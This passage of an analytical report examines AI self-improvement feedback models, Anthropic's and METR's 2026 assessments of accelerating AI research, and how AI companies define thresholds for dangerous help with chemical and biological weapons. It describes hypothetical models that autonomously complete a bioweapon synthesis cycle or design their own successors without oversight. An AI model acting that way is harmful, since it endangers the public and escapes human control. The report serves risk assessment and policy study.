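That result depends heavily on which measure of efficiency goes into it. Cunningham and colleagues list five published estimates, which give very different values of r if effort triples each year:

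| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Main training phase, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Main training phase, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Main training phase, estimate from 2024 | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All training and software, estimate from 2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All training and software, estimate from 2026 | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The last two rows are closer to what the model needs, since an automated researcher benefits from improvements at every stage. They also differ the most, though they are supposed to measure the same quantity. The implied values run from 0.4 to 2.1, almost the same range that Forethought reached by judgement, so the 2026 figures barely narrow it.

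### Researchers also need chips

The main objection to the loop is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development went into the final training of its products. The rest went into experiments. If the number of researchers grows a hundredfold but the number of chips stays the same, most of the researchers might end up waiting for chips.

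How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips. This elasticity measures the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. Above 1, a large supply of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

As an example, suppose that researchers (L) and chips (E) are equally important at first, and that

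effort = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E. The company keeps its chips at E = 1 and multiplies its researchers.

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 100 times | r needed to keep accelerating at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 101 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 1.1 |

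At an elasticity of 0.5, effort can at most double, however many researchers the company adds. The project in the previous section, with ten days of work and twenty of waiting, has the same elasticity. Its ceiling is 1.5 rather than 2 because waiting takes up more of the time.

The last column uses a small extension of the model. Let p be the percentage by which research effort grows when software improves by 1%. The first version of the model set p at 1. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − p) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up only if

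r × p > 1.

With an elasticity of 0.5, p shrinks towards zero as the researchers multiply, and no realistic r can save the loop. With an elasticity of 2, p climbs back towards 1. (The r here has to come from data that count chips as part of the effort. Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2 already allows for fixed chips, so it should be compared with 1.)

Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote the September paper, tried in 2025 to infer it from how companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and computing power. Their results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must get bigger as the best models do.

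The dispute largely depends on that question. Forethought's first reply to the objection is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If an efficiency gain halves that requirement, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. The numbers of researchers and experiments then grow by the same factor, so p stays at 1 whatever the elasticity. But if a useful experiment must always use, say, a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run, an efficiency gain improves the models in the experiments without allowing more experiments, and chips remain as scarce as before.

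There is some evidence that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Automated researchers could also plan their experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run and stop it once the answer was clear. Or they could focus on work that needs few chips, such as improving prompts and tools. Forethought concedes that progress might be slower with these workarounds than with more chips.

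The evidence against runaway progress is that some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that efficiency has improved faster for large models than for small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would add nothing until a company had enough computing power to use it, and automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful discoveries. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build large models. Researchers who couldn't get more chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that work with the chips they had.

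The supply of chips won't stay fixed, because better AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to a later version of their model and find that they can cause runaway progress even if the software loop alone is too weak to do so. They expect the economic loops to be slower, though, and politics could slow them further. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

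### Is the loop strong enough now?

AI doesn't have to do all the research to meet the condition r × p > 1. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback from today's systems is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Historically, doubling the computing power used for training has raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. If r is 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency must at least double research effort for progress to speed up, or roughly 15% more effort per point.

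They estimate the actual figure at 9%. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and the authors assume that it made little difference at the start of the period. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound rate of 9% a point. At that rate, a doubling of software raises research effort by about half, so p is a little under 0.6. The productivity gain would have had to be about tenfold to reach the threshold.

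The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, partly because people overrate their own gains and partly because human labour is only one part of research. If the true gain was twofold, p would be below 0.3.

However, 9% is an average, and the latest models may be well above it. Eight points that each added 3%, followed by eight that each added 15%, would also produce almost a fourfold gain, and the most recent improvements would then already be at the threshold. The result also assumes that r is 1. With the highest estimate of efficiency gains, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which is below the 9% average. That conclusion requires generous readings of both r and the staff survey, but neither is absurd. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that no runaway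 was under way over those months as a whole, but it is only weak evidence about the next few months.

A test by METR suggests one reason why p might be low. It involved speeding up the training of a small language model, a public project in which 82 successive improvements had already made training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026), human contributors need about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, which costs roughly $2,500. METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the AI systems found their first improvements cheaply, then levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding more. If that held for research in general, a company couldn't get much further by running more copies of its AI. But the curve for AI comes from a single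 run, on a problem that people had already worked on for years.

### What could stop it later

A loop that meets the condition today might not meet it for long. Suppose that training a model has two stages that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. After that, even eliminating the stage would save only another 5. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve uses nearly all the computing power. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and least with choosing a new design for the whole model.

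For the same reason, progress might speed up for only some abilities. Systems could improve quickly at optimising algorithms but slowly at work where data are scarce or success is hard to judge.

Training time is another limit. In the simple model with r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 18 months. By the twentieth, each takes less than a week. Leading models take months to train, so the loop couldn't keep that pace unless training became much faster. Forethought argues that it could. A company that made training 30 times as efficient might use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a model with 10 times the effective computing power.

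*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can reach infinity at a fixed date only if the time needed for each cycle of AI improvement rapidly approaches zero. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. If each generation took a month and multiplied ability by 2, then 3, then 4, growth would keep accelerating, but ability would be finite in every month. That would still be alarming, so Ord's result is a better argument against growth reaching infinity than against a dangerous acceleration.

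Some research also has to happen in sequence, because one experiment depends on the result of another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July 2026 report for Epoch AI in which Phil Trammell argued that limits on parallel work could delay runaway progress even after AI had taken over all research.

### Automation and acceleration are separate events

Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. They call an acceleration self-sustaining once AI alone can speed up progress, without any growth in human staff or training compute. A company could automate its research with r × p at 0.7. AI could then do all the work of its human researchers, but progress would still slow down after the initial burst.

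The acceleration could also come before complete automation. AI systems that did most of the research might push r × p above 1 for a while, until the remaining human work limited progress. A company that waited for complete automation before looking for a runaway would miss this. But a rising share of AI-written code or AI-run experiments isn't enough to show a runaway, a term that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves for improvements that keep adding to the capacity for further improvement.

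In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor unaided. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 8%. These forecasts were made nine months apart, with different information, but one person could consistently hold both views because Clark's forecast is about automation and METR's is about speed.

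With a threshold based on speed, a company can also mistake a fading loop for a runaway one, or the reverse. In the example with r = 0.7, software starts out improving three times as fast as in 2025, then falls below the 2025 pace within about 13 months. A company that looked only at the first few months would see a dramatic acceleration that was already fading. A loop with r = 1.2 that started at the 2025 pace would run away, but it would take about three years to triple that pace and would look unremarkable for most of that time. Anthropic's speed test guards against mistaking a fading loop for a runaway one by requiring a judgment about whether the trend is likely to bring greater acceleration. It does less to catch a runaway loop that starts slowly, because the pace must double before the trend counts.

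To tell the two apart early, a company would have to know whether each equal gain was taking less time than the last with its staff and chips held constant. No company will hold them constant, so companies have to estimate r and p instead. An outsider would need to know how fast the company's algorithms are improving, how it divides its research budget between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and how many of its technical advances come from AI. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on what companies spend on running AI researchers.

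## Has a self-improvement threshold been crossed?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at a doubled rate of progress. On 10 November 2026, the company told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on a forecast. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR, which spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. Neither organisation claims that AI now builds its successors without people.

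### Anthropic's statements in 2026

For most of the year, Anthropic argued that it had not reached the self-improvement threshold. In its February report on the risks of its models, it argued that automated research posed little catastrophic risk so far. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

In April, Mythos Preview scored well above the trend of earlier Claude models. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advance and concluded that they had made it without significant help from AI. But thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* explains that the interviews could only reveal how much earlier models had helped. Any effect of Mythos itself on research would take some months to appear.

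By August Anthropic was less sure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's view that AI had sped up research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version of the August risk report and calculated from its figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. According to Zinner, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

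The first public version of the prospectus, on 26 October, warned that Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November, the company added that this had already happened to it. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but that "we have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold". On 10 November, it removed the second statement and reported the determination.

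| Date | Document | Estimated pace (earlier pace = 1) | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Below 2 | Not met |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | No sustained doubling |
| By early November | Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | – |
| 2 November | First amended prospectus | None given | "May imminently meet" |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 | – |
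| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | 1.88 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | None given | Met, on expectation |

The same amendment set a price of $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A prospectus is an odd place to announce a safety finding, and two days later Zinner had found no separate announcement. Anthropic may have included the finding because faster research might attract investors, or because leaving a known risk out of a prospectus invites lawsuits.

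### How the last two statements fit together

The policy applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. In the system card, the company considered whether its use of Mythos 5.2 was doubling the pace of its research. In the prospectus, it considered "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". If the pace is 1.88 times the baseline and rising, the company can consistently believe that the pace has not yet doubled but soon will.

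Anthropic also had newer models than the one it was releasing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three that METR examined under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the last of them in September or October. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, so at least one stronger model already existed when Anthropic published the card.

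The same commentator thinks the card is wrong even about the present. Its estimate of 1.88 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and when Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the fits gave a doubling or more. These figures suggest that a doubling has probably not occurred, which is roughly what the company wrote, but they do not rule it out. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, and by that standard Mythos 5.2 would be over the threshold.

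The blogger also suspects Anthropic of weakening the released model to keep it below the threshold. METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. The difference is worth asking about, but it doesn't establish Anthropic's motive.

The determination is harder to check than the card. Anthropic has not told investors which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not publish them because Anthropic redacted them. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a fuller account of where the company stands in relation to its policy.

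The determination does not mean that AI can now improve itself autonomously, though some headlines overstated it. *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, an article on the Romanian site Playtech, explains this in its text, but its headline describes an alarm about AI "capable of improving itself". Anthropic's staff still direct the research, mostly using Claude as an assistant. The company's other test, whether its models could replace all its researchers, has not been met. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.2 is not close to meeting it, and METR thinks it unlikely that the model could fully automate the work.

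In its 2 November filing, Anthropic wrote that it does not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and create new models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

METR's main public evidence is a score called the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index rates models' ability and tests' difficulty on the same scale. A model's chance of passing a test depends on how far its ability exceeds the test's difficulty, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. According to hugobowne's explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal.

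To look for an acceleration, Anthropic draws two connected straight lines through the scores of its best models over time. If the first line rises by b₁ points a year and the second by b₂, then

acceleration = b₂ ÷ b₁.

For a break in October 2025, METR reports a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in the fit. Given other sources of uncertainty, METR would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

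The policy describes progress in effective scale, with a 9-fold gain, or 3.2 doublings, in a normal year. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 4.5 points per doubling on Epoch's public index, that corresponds to about 14 points. Anthropic measured a similar gain of 13.6 points a year on its own index for its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The match could be luck, since the internal and public scores are not directly comparable. Nobody knows whether a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

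### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, but stresses that this figure is uncertain.

AI's share of the increase matters a great deal, because the pace must also be double what Anthropic would manage now without significant help from AI. If the pace between March 2024 and October 2025 is 1, a pace of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9. If AI supplied 80% of that increase, or 0.72, the pace without AI would be 1.18.

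| Share of the increase due to AI | Pace without AI | Speed-up due to AI | Pace needed to double it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.45 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 1.18 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

On METR's central estimate, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast, so the company is further from its threshold than the figure of 1.9 suggests. This simple calculation may understate the speedup, because AI already helped somewhat in the earlier period and progress without it would have been slower than the table assumes. It could also overstate the speedup, because the policy uses the fastest sustained pace of the past and METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

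Specialists with access to more of the evidence also disagree. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, after reading her colleagues' report and the policy, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi, quotes her and notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their change of mind deserves some extra credence because it went against their expectations.

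Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR held about 15 interviews and saw records of computing power, algorithmic efficiency and unreleased models. It then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would be a real drawback. But the public version rests mainly on benchmark scores, the easiest part of the case to criticise. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

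### What the automation figures measure

Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly, and in September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude still does this work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure could rise without any change in how the research is done if a model overestimates the importance of AI's contribution.

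The rise is still striking, but it is weak evidence of when the share will approach 100%, because the forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through the two figures reaches 51% in February 2027. If the odds that Claude leads a given piece of work instead keep growing by the same factor every six months, the share is above 90% by then. Extrapolating from Anthropic's data, the writer Benjamin Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

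The share of code written by AI is even less informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude produced more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems, up from the low single digits before early 2025. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company's engineers also shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Progress clearly did not increase eightfold as well. Claude may write programs that nobody would have bothered with before, and somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running.

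Employees report even larger effects. In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had raised the same concern about an earlier survey, and asked Anthropic to disclose the exact question and how long people spent answering.

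Even if the polls were accurate, they would be consistent with a much smaller gain in the company's overall pace of research. Suppose 52% of a research project's time goes on work that AI speeds up, and the rest on waiting for experiments. Speeding up that work 6-fold makes the whole project 1.8 times as fast, and speeding it up 12-fold makes the project 1.9 times as fast. Staff could therefore feel their productivity double over a summer while the pace of research barely changed.

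OpenAI's figures concern a different milestone. On 6 September the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A success rate that counts those tasks measures people and agents working together, and the agents alone would score less than half as well.

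The milestone is not one of the levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework's High level is set at a mid-career engineer, and an intern who often needs help falls short of that. OpenAI's next goal, to be met by March 2028, is an AI researcher that can advance the field.

### What outsiders have found

Researchers outside the companies have looked for the same abilities and found less. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

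Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. The company reports that one of them, Mythos 5.2, solves a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. But METR describes the model's advance over its predecessor as one on verifiable tasks, where a grader can tell whether an answer is right. In the Kirgis study, the authors had to judge whether a result was worth anything. Automated research could become very good at verifiable tasks and remain poor at work that requires this kind of judgment, and a benchmark index would mostly measure progress on the verifiable tasks.

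On one reading, OpenAI's results point in a similar direction. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam finds that the performance of OpenAI's models on real research tasks has been flat. This counts against the expectation that higher scores turn directly into faster research, but it cannot establish what happened at Anthropic because it concerns a different company's models.

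METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, might once have provided a check. The method needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, and METR is running out of tasks that models can't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already described its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

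Mythos Preview was even harder to measure. METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person at least 16 hours. Anthropic estimates that horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, the interval covers almost eleven months of progress, so a model could be well ahead of the trend or well behind it and still get the same result.

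### Two indices, two answers

Epoch AI's public index has not lost its upper range in the same way, but it shows no recent doubling. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score can come from any company's model, whereas Anthropic's index tracks Claude.

Naam used the difference to challenge Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. He converted the model's score to Epoch's scale and found that Claude had gone from trailing OpenAI's models to narrowly leading them, while the field as a whole had not accelerated. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that the comparison was meaningful. Naam's point is a good argument about whether AI progress in general has sped up. However, Anthropic's threshold concerns its own progress, and a company that catches up with its rivals has moved faster than they have.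 The reason is still unclear, since catching up is easier when others have already shown what works.

The two indices also contain different tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of the gap between them. His best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and to long tasks that a model does on its own, while mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because programming matters more to a feedback loop. That is sensible, but it means relying on an index that the company builds largely from private tests of its own models.

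### A jump or a faster trend?

A single good model can look like an acceleration when there are few models to compare. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above the same trend. This suggested that Anthropic had made one jump, perhaps by learning to train a larger model, and that the underlying pace had not changed.

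Suppose that was true, and that progress returned to 13.6 points a year immediately after a jump of 5.8. Anyone who divided the total gain by the time elapsed would get these ratios to the old pace:

| Length of the period | One jump, then the old pace | A lasting doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.85 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 1.43 | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 1.21 | 2.0 |

After six months the two explanations are almost impossible to tell apart, and only data from a longer period can distinguish them. METR's estimate of 1.9 covers about a year and is well above 1.43. However, a fitted line gives more weight to a jump in the middle of the period than this simple division does, so a jump six months into the year would appear as an acceleration of roughly 1.6, which is inside METR's confidence interval.

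Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that, with its newest models included, a change of slope describes its scores better than the one-time jump it had reported before. Much of the support comes from unreleased models. A reader who had only the public models' scores could still see a jump at Mythos and little other change. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so the case for a lasting acceleration depends on a few recent scores, most from tests that only Anthropic can run.

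## What counts as dangerous help with weapons of mass destruction?

Weapons thresholds concern how AI could help people outside the company that builds it, whereas self-improvement thresholds concern what it does inside the company. Before a developer can test anything, it has to decide whether the person getting help is a novice, part of an expert team or working for a state weapons programme. Any definition of dangerous help also has to specify whether the weapon is known or novel, and whether it is enough for the model to provide information or it must get the user all the way to an attack. Finally, the definition has to account for what the user could have done without the model.

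The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that its members' policies shared one core threshold, with slight variations. A model crosses it if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological weapon. The members agreed less about help to experts, and their answers to the other questions also differ. In the table, CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons. Microsoft's entry dates from May 2025 and may be out of date.

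| Definition | Who gets help | With what | How far | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical weapon | Creating it | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical: expert test | An expert | Highly dangerous novel weapon | Developing it | None stated |
| OpenAI, Critical: autonomy test | Nobody; the model works alone | Regulated or novel biological agent | The full engineering or synthesis cycle | None stated |
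| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential | Creating or obtaining it, and deploying it | None stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team without a leading specialist | Novel chemical or biological weapon, as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | From design to deployment | Best AI of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Any CBRN weapon | "Reference scenarios" that add severe expected harm | No generative AI |
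| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled person, or an expert | Known CBRN weapon for the low-skilled person, highly dangerous novel one for the expert | Development and delivery for the known weapon, development for the novel one | Whatever is available now |
| California, SB 53 | Anyone | Any CBRN weapon | Creation or release | Public information from sources other than AI models |

SB 53 defines a risk that developers must manage, not a level of ability. Its phrase "expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help, so it covers a model that gives a novice the advice an expert would give.

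Companies differ even on what "novice" means. OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a basic technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. Microsoft would class someone with that degree as medium-skilled and has a separate category for people who know less. None of the definitions mentions a state programme, although one of Anthropic's earlier thresholds did.

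### Information or the whole path

An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so help with one stage can matter a great deal or very little, depending on how likely that stage is to fail without it. Suppose a project has five stages, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of four and a 2% chance of completing the fifth. The chance of finishing is 0.5⁴ × 0.02, or one in 800. If a model raised the chance at the hardest stage to 50%, success would be 25 times as likely, at one in 32. Making the other four stages certain would make success only 16 times as likely, because 49 in 50 attempts would still fail at the hardest stage.

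Advice may also not help much with the hard stage. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information alone may not get a novice past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory. It therefore recommends using the novice threshold mainly to decide when a model needs closer study or stronger safeguards. OpenAI tests models on five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release. However, a model can reach OpenAI's High level by helping a novice create a weapon, even if the novice can't deliver it.

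Some policies also require the help to be reliable. Amazon's threshold in May 2025 was a model that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon. A model that gave a novice a 2% chance of success, like the chatbot in the first section's example, would not meet this threshold, but it could still be dangerous because a terrorist may need to succeed only once.

### More attackers or worse attacks

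Helping novices with known weapons mainly increases the number of people who can carry out an attack, while helping experts with novel weapons mainly increases the worst harm an attack could do. OpenAI bases its two levels, High and Critical, on this difference. It associates High with more frequent terrorism of a familiar kind, and Critical with a new kind of weapon that could kill millions.

The following figures are invented. Twenty novices a year attempt an attack with a known weapon, and one expert team attempts one every ten years. Without AI, a successful attack by either group would kill 1,000 people. AI then either improves the novices' chances of success or lets the expert team switch to a novel weapon that is harder to make but could kill a million.

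| Attackers | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Successful attacks | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 20 | 0.1% | 1,000 | One in 50 years | 20 |
| Novices with AI | 20 | 2% | 1,000 | One in 2.5 years | 400 |
| Experts without AI | 0.1 | 10% | 1,000 | One in 100 years | 10 |
| Experts with AI and a novel weapon | 0.1 | 2% | 1,000,000 | One in 500 years | 2,000 |

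The experts succeed less often with AI than without it, because they have chosen a harder project, but expected deaths rise 200-fold. The danger from novices would also be much easier to observe. They would carry out about eight attacks over twenty years, which would be an obvious change. The chance of even one attack with the novel weapon in that time would be about 4%, so twenty years without one would be almost no evidence about whether the danger was real.

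The division isn't perfect, because an attack by someone with little skill isn't necessarily small. If a known agent could also kill a million people, the novices' 0.4 attacks a year would cause 400,000 expected deaths a year, far more than anything else in the table. Anthropic's CB-1 covers this possibility because it concerns known weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

Companies also disagree about which kind of help is worse. OpenAI puts helping experts make novel weapons on the higher level, and Anthropic recommends stricter protection for CB-2 than for CB-1. Microsoft includes both kinds of help at each level. It rates a model Critical if the model significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person who wants a known weapon, or helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel one. Its High level covers help for a science graduate who wants a known weapon,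 or for an expert developing a less dangerous novel one. So a model that made weapons accessible to people with no scientific training could be Critical for Microsoft and only High for OpenAI.

Google DeepMind has no separate level for experts or novel weapons. Its main level depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale", so it could cover both halves of the table. Expected harm depends on how many people attempt attacks and how often they succeed, so this level is closer to a risk threshold than the other companies' definitions are. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower level for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. The framework doesn't give a death toll that separates the two.

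### Replacing one of a few hundred specialists

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to be about help to governments. In March 2025 the company added a level for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes that had their own expert teams. A model could reach that level by designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or dramatically lowering technical barriers. Anthropic last revised the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern".

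The threshold now concerns a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. To make and deploy a novel weapon, the team would still have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic gives "hundreds" as an example). A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of that specialist and complete the whole project, from designing the agent to spreading it. The weapon must also be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

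Scarcity matters because few of these specialists would agree to help. Suppose there are 300, each with a one in a thousand chance of being willing to work for a group planning mass murder. There is then a 74% chance that none of them is willing. In that case, the group couldn't hire one however much money it had. But a model that could do the specialist's job could help any number of groups that got past its safeguards.

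This definition is more precise than "substantially uplift" because it specifies who the team lacks and what it must be able to do without them. It is still very hard to test, because testers can't let a team finish such a project to see whether the model was good enough. They have to compare the model with specialists on harmless or partial tasks and use their judgment for the rest.

The definition also leaves out some help to governments that already employ these specialists and so don't need a substitute for them. A model that made the specialists' work three times as fast could have met the 2025 wording, which counted faster work, without meeting the current one. Anthropic's threshold for automated research partly fills this gap, because it lists weapons development among the fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. For now, the company assesses that threshold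 only for research on AI.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's expert test is easier to meet than CB-2 in several respects. The model has to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, but OpenAI doesn't require that the expert would otherwise have had to recruit a world-leading specialist. The model also doesn't have to help deploy the threat. OpenAI gives the example of a novel agent comparable to those in the top class of the CDC, the American public health agency, which it describes as combining high mortality with ease of transmission.

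The autonomy test has no equivalent in Anthropic's policy. A model meets it if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention". The agent can be a known one that governments already regulate. These hypothetical models show where the two companies would disagree:

| What the model can do | Anthropic, CB-2 | OpenAI, Critical |
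|---|---|---|
| Replace a leading specialist throughout a funded team's novel-weapon project | Yes | Yes |
| Enable an expert to develop a novel pandemic agent, but not to deploy it | No, if deployment still requires a leading specialist | Yes |
| Make a known, regulated agent in an automated laboratory with no human help | No | Yes |
| Triple the speed of a state's own specialists | No | Unclear |

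OpenAI doesn't separately explain why a known agent belongs at Critical, its level for unprecedented dangers. The risk it describes there is that the ability to create novel agents will spread, which fits the expert test much better. There is still a reasonable case for including autonomy, because a secret weapons project needs skilled people, who can make mistakes, refuse to continue or tell the police. A model that did all the work would remove those obstacles even if the agent was already known.

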